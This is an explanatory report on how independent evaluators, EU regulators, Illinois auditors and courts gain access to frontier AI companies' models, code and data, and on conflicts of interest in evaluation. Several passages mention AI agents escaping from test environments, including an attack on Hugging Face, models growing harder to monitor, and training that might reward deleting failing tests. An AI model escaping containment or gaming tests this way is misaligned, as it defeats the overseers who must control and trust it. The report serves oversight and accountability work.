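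In September, before the negotiations finished, evaluators tried to set common terms by publishing an open letter with minimum conditions. More than 200 researchers signed it, including the Nobel Prize winner Geoffrey Hinton. They called for independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. They also argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess.

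A common position among evaluators would help, because a company can easily reject one evaluator's demands and hire another. OpenAI's four sets of terms suggest that the letter has not produced one so far. Transluce will at least describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, so readers could compare them with those of other evaluators who use it.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

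The demand for protection from retaliation soon became relevant to employees as well as evaluators, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Tomek Korbak, was the technical contact for two of the investigators.

OpenAI's stated reason, as thezvi describes it, was some form of inappropriate information sharing during an outside safety collaboration. The three researchers have since said they worry that OpenAI is retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. Mikita Balesni, one of the three, said that in the week he left, outside auditors were negotiating with the company over small improvements to their access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access. Korbak called the pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to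 abandon quietly.

Their accounts don't establish why OpenAI dismissed them. A company can legitimately discipline staff who disclose information without permission, and outsiders don't know what the three shared. The three also have a grievance, but their description of the negotiations fits the terms OpenAI later announced.

Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could also affect the evaluators' work. Apollo and Transluce need employees to volunteer information, but an employee who has seen colleagues lose their jobs over sharing information with outsiders may answer only the questions asked. OpenAI could reduce this risk by publishing a clear rule on what staff may tell an assessor without fear of punishment.

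### Accenture's business with Anthropic

Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator in September, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. The two already had a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, Tom's Guide reports, and Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation work. The arrangement appears to break the open letter's rule on commercial ties.

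It is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own criteria, under which evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, so it may meet a strict reading of this test. But a business that sells services built around Claude would still have a reason to avoid a finding that frightened customers.

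Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report, so independence and transparency are critical. Anthropic has acknowledged that nobody has settled the standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding, and it was discussing pilots in which non-profits would use their own money. Evaluators can criticise clients who pay them, as Trail of Bits' blunt audit reports show. Accenture's joint business with Anthropic is the larger problem, because Accenture could lose more than the evaluation contract by criticising Anthropic.

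The non-profits also face pressure, because they need the companies' permission to return and both companies choose their evaluators. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it can probably afford to leave an agreement, but it couldn't easily replace the access it would lose.

### What the programmes had published

By 23 November 2026, neither programme had produced a report that clearly came from its embedded evaluators, judging by the announcements and METR's list of publications. METR published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November, after the access began, but the list doesn't attribute them to the embedded team.

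Most of the work probably came before Anthropic's announcement. The October review appeared five days after the announcement. METR spent 11 weeks on the November review, so if it worked until publication, it started around 20 August, eight weeks before the announcement.

Anthropic heavily redacted the November review, although its terms for embedded evaluators allow only narrow redactions. Either the review came under an older agreement, or the categories of permitted redactions are much broader than they sound. METR's first report under the new terms should show which.

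OpenAI's assessors had barely had time to start. Transluce's six weeks were due to begin in early December and end around mid-January. If Apollo had started on the day of the announcement, its four months would run until mid-March 2027.

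## Access required by law or ordered by a court

A public authority with the right legal powers doesn't need a developer's permission for access, whereas Anthropic can ask METR's team to leave and OpenAI decides which of its employees Apollo may talk to. The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, grants the widest powers of this kind. State laws, proposals and voluntary agreements in the United States are newer and much weaker, but US courts can order a company to let an opponent in a lawsuit inspect its data or code.

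### What the European Commission may demand

The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises general-purpose AI models through its AI Office. *Article 92* of the EU's AI Act allows the office to evaluate a model to check whether the company is obeying the Act, if the information the company has supplied is insufficient. The office may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale harm that the most advanced models could cause across the EU, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of scientific experts. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

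The Commission may then request access to the model through an API or by other technical means, "including source code". The request must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for refusing.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, specifies what access the Commission may request. Depending on the evaluation's purpose, it may ask for the source code, the weights, the infrastructure hosting the model, or the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. The access can include everything the company's own employees have. As written, this is the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised evaluators and that OpenAI's agreements did not provide.

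Neither text specifies whether "source code" includes the code that trained the model. A company could argue that it doesn't, because the Act refers to access to the model, and a finished model runs without its training code. The Commission could reply that many employees can read the training code and that some evaluations would be pointless without it. For example, an evaluator checking whether training rewarded a model for deleting failing tests needs to see how the code calculated the reward. The Commission seems to have the better argument, but a court may have to decide.

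The Commission may also make the company switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, which would help stop the company from tailoring its model to the tests. But companies also use such logs to detect theft, so the Commission would need to keep reliable records of its own.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, either from a list of applicants or directly from the scientific panel. It must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, but METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and SecureBio all have recent agreements with OpenAI or Anthropic, so the rule could count against the organisations with the most evaluation experience.

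Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a company that intentionally or negligently fails to give access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million:

€15 million ÷ 0.03 = €500 million

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or order its withdrawal, which would probably worry a large developer more than the fine.

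### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

The Commission's powers are meant for cases where ordinary supervision fails. For routine checks, the EU relies on its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which most of the leading developers have signed. According to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the code requires developers to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, unless a model is comparably safe to one already assessed or the developer can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. Evaluators should get adequate access, which may include a model's internal values, its chain of thought and a version with the fewest safeguards. Charnock and colleagues try to define "adequate" more precisely with their three access levels.

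The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) defines an independent evaluator as one that does not depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management, and whose conclusions the developer does not control. The definition does not cover the right to publish those conclusions, so SecureBio could be free to reach its own view of Anthropic's risk report and still need the company's approval to publish that view.

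The Code also requires developers to keep a detailed description of each model's architecture for the AI Office. Architecture is one of the exceptions in METR's agreement with Anthropic, so the regulator can ask for information that the best-placed private evaluator may not see. The public gets much less, because developers publish summaries of their risk reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information.

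### Requests for information, but no demand for code

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Its page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says the Commission prefers to start with technical discussions and will use formal powers if those aren't enough.

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August. Mätzler's firm represents AI companies in the EU, so he may have more direct knowledge, but the office could also have sent the requests on different days. One set covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies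 that had not published the required summary of their training data.

Requests for information are a much weaker tool than inspections because the company writes the answers. In November, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters in Lisbon that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents in which their agents escaped from tests (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She said the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies did not always know what their own agents were doing. On 6 November, the Commission had sent both companies further questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter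 #115*.

In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. As far as the public record shows, nobody had yet used Article 92 to read a frontier developer's source code.

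The Hugging Face attack would be an awkward first case. The Act has exemptions for research, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether it covers models that escape from a testing environment. Most of the agents ran on an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release. If the Act doesn't apply to that model, the Commission can't use Article 92 to demand access to the one METR and Redwood's investigators most needed to run.

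The Commission has arguments on its side. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Under the Code, developers also commit to reporting serious incidents throughout a model's life, and serious cybersecurity breaches within five days. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its agents were responsible, so under that deadline its first report was due by 25 July. The remaining agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use.

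The Commission is also preparing to test models itself. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing Heise, the Commission is building its own secure environments for this and is in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic. These environments would let it check some claims companies make about their models.

### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, report that Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, which gives the signing date as 7 July, says the audit requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027,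 but the annual audits start in 2028.

The auditor checks whether the developer follows its own safety framework. The law requires each large developer to publish one and update it every year. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the framework must cover the assessment of catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, internal governance, outside evaluations and the company's internal use of its models. The law also sets rules for auditors' access.

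Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every new model for hacking ability before employees use it. The auditor could compare the test records with the records of internal use, and might discover that engineers had used one model for three weeks before anyone tested it. That would be a clear breach, and the auditor could prove it without reading any code. If the developer promised that an automatic monitor would block certain actions, the auditor would have good reason to ask for the monitor's code. But if the developer promised only "appropriate testing", the auditor would have little to check. Developers write these frameworks, so they have an incentive to keep the promises vague.

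Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act*, a summary by a company that sells technology to governments, says the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer. The public will get a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, and the state's emergency management agency and attorney general will receive the audit. These reports should be useful even with redactions, because the developer can't withhold a bad one as the client of a private audit can. But if the developer chooses what to redact, readers may have the same problem as with METR's November review of Anthropic.

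Only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, and the penalties are small. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, $1 million is 0.005% of a year's sales, whereas the Commission can impose a fine of 3%. A company might rationally prefer the Illinois fine to an embarrassing audit, although refusing to obey a safety law would also embarrass it.

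### California's bills

Two California bills from 2025 concern the auditors more than their access. SB 813, in its original form, would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, and would have given developers a defence in lawsuits over injuries or property damage. That defence would have given developers a reason to cooperate without a threat of fines. But the certifying bodies would have had a reason to be lenient, because they would have competed for developers' business.

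AB 1405 would require people who audit AI systems under state law to register with a state agency and follow rules of conduct, but it would not itself give them a right to see any company's code. Neither bill had produced a requirement like Illinois's by July 2026, when Latham & Watkins wrote that the Illinois audit had no equivalent in California or New York law.

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. But Goyal and colleagues point out that the law defines these so narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk outside an evaluation, that the Hugging Face attack did not count.

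### Federal proposals and voluntary agreements

No federal law required audits of frontier developers when Goyal and colleagues published their paper in late November 2026, although some bills proposed them. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would put oversight of frontier AI under a civilian-led federal framework, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. Co-sponsor Lori Trahan argued that this oversight belongs in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned". Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

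Trahan was objecting to a voluntary scheme that the White House agreed with leading AI companies in August. The government did not publish it, so outsiders know about it from press reports and anonymous sources. A developer may hand over a closed model, as close to its finished form as possible, for up to 30 days before release. Officials from several agencies review it in a high-security environment. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, and the tests used to decide this may be classified.

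Officials could learn a good deal about a model's hacking ability this way. But the scheme reportedly focuses on nearly finished models, so they would learn little about how training had produced a problem. It also seems to exclude open-weight models. Smaller companies worry that customers will prefer models that appear to have government approval, and they can't judge how serious this risk is without seeing the rules.

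On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as a promise to "self-police". It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. The auditor would presumably see only what the company agreed to show.

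| Measure | Who examines the company or model | What they examine | What the public gets | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | AI Office or experts the Commission appoints | The model, potentially including source code, weights and infrastructure | Not guaranteed; the Commission must protect business secrets | In force; no known use against a frontier developer |
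| EU Code of Practice | Independent evaluators | Systemic risks of the model | Summaries of risk reports, where necessary | In use by companies that signed it |
| Illinois SB 315 | Independent auditor hired by the developer | Compliance with the developer's own framework | Summary and redacted report | Signed; audits start in 2028 |
| August federal scheme | Officials from several agencies | Nearly finished closed models | Nothing required, as far as reports show | Voluntary and unpublished |
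| White House accord | External auditor | The company's controls | No enforceable right to a report | Voluntary |

### Inspecting OpenAI's training data for a lawsuit

Courts already compel access to AI companies' private material through discovery, in which each side of a lawsuit has to show the other relevant evidence. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles to train their models. To prove this, its lawyers needed to search the training data, which OpenAI does not publish.

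OpenAI provided two virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on a larger system, for lawyers and experts from the Times and the Daily News to search the data. In a parallel case brought by book authors, OpenAI required the authors' representatives to work at its San Francisco office on a secured computer with no internet connection. They signed a nondisclosure agreement and could not bring in phones or recording devices. They could take notes but not copy the data.

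In a letter to the court on 20 November 2024, the news organisations said they had spent more than 150 hours searching since the start of that month. They said that on 14 November OpenAI's engineers had erased the programs and search results stored on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without the original folder structure and file names. The news organisations said they therefore couldn't use it to work out where OpenAI had used their articles, and had to redo a week's work. They had no reason to believe OpenAI had erased it deliberately, but argued that the company could better search its own data.

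OpenAI denied deleting evidence. It replied two days later that the news organisations had asked for a change to the machine's configuration, and that this change had removed the folder structure and some file names from one drive. It said the drive was meant only for temporary storage and there was no reason to think any files were actually lost.

OpenAI and the news organisations agree that OpenAI's work on the machine removed the folder structure and file names, and neither claims that the training data itself disappeared. They disagree about who was responsible and how much it mattered. The public letters don't settle either question, but the news organisations' complaint about the file names makes technical sense, because a folder's name might be the only record of which dataset a matching article came from, and so of which model OpenAI trained on it.

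The episode also shows the weakness of working on the other side's computers. OpenAI could not send its opponent a copy of the data and still protect it, but it could have let the inspectors keep encrypted backups of their own results on a separate machine. A neutral expert appointed by the court could have held the key.

### What an inspection can answer

A search of the training data can establish whether a particular article is there, how many copies there are, and sometimes where they came from. An expert might break each article into overlapping runs of 20 words and look for the same runs in the data. A single match could be a quotation on another website, but hundreds of consecutive matches would be strong evidence of a full copy. Even this takes time with a large dataset. If the data filled 50 terabytes and the machine could read 500 megabytes a second, one pass would take:

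50,000,000 megabytes ÷ 500 = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours

A lawyer who wants to prove that ChatGPT reproduces articles still has to query the model, and the court has to decide whether copying those articles for training was lawful.

The dispute in November 2024 was about data, but American courts also order inspections of source code, especially in patent cases. A model order used by the federal court in northern California puts the code on a secured computer without internet access and lets the reviewer request paper copies of limited portions. Reviewers could learn things from code that they can't learn from the data. For example, the Times also alleges that OpenAI removed copyright information from its articles. If a data-cleaning program deleted authors' names and copyright notices, the code would show this directly, and its comments or change history might show why.

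The code would be just as useful for answering safety questions, but inspectors in a copyright case have no mandate to investigate them. An expert who found a broken filter for dangerous biology while looking for news articles would normally have no right to publish the finding. Courts usually issue a protective order that limits the use of confidential material to the lawsuit and access to named people. Findings become public when a party relies on them in a motion or at trial, and even then the judge may allow redactions. If the parties settle, most of the evidence may never become public.

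There are fair reasons for this secrecy. The court forces a company to show its secrets to an opponent before anyone has proved wrongdoing, and suing a rival should not be enough to make those secrets public. But the secrecy also makes litigation a poor substitute for a safety audit, even when the inspectors have excellent access.

In its formal proceedings against a company, the Commission has more control over what stays secret than METR has under its agreements. It can require the company to justify each claim of business secrecy, and it can reject a claim if there is an overriding interest in disclosure. The company gets at least a week to object before the Commission decides. The Commission can therefore challenge redactions without relying on the evaluator, whose future access may depend on the company's goodwill.

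### Objections to compelled access

Compelled access could expose secrets. Goyal and colleagues note that people have used even ordinary API access to extract training data and copy a model's abilities. Source code and weights would be much more valuable to a thief. A regulator that collected them from several developers would also become an attractive target.

The safeguards proposed for private evaluators would also help here, especially having experts work on the company's premises. The Commission's rules allow on-site work and require outside experts to maintain security measures and keep what they see confidential. Some risk would remain, but developers already accept a similar risk when they give their own employees access.

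Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers. Illinois exempts companies with revenue of $500 million or less from its audits, and a developer above that limit can afford one. The AI Act applies to many more providers, and answering the Commission's questions is a heavier burden for the small ones. In either case, staff time may matter more than fees, because the engineers who can explain the training code to an inspector are probably the ones the company can least spare.

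The shortage of qualified inspectors is harder to answer. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, published before the enforcement powers took effect, only 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the policy non-profit Pour Demain found the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Even the ExecuTorch audit left large parts of that project unexamined, and a frontier developer's training code is probably much larger.

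The Commission can hire outside experts, but strict independence rules limit who qualifies. It could train more people, pay enough to compete with the developers, or use language models to search the code, as researchers did with open-source AI projects. It could also concentrate on narrow questions. Forty inspectors could not certify the whole codebase, but two might be able to check in a few weeks whether a safety monitor ran throughout a training run.

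Uuk describes an open letter in which Pour Demain and other organisations ask the EU to build this kind of capacity. They point out that the Act's most demanding obligations still rest on what developers declare about themselves, and suggest checking developers' computing power figures and evaluation results. Those would be sensible places to start, because the claims are specific enough for an inspector to disprove.
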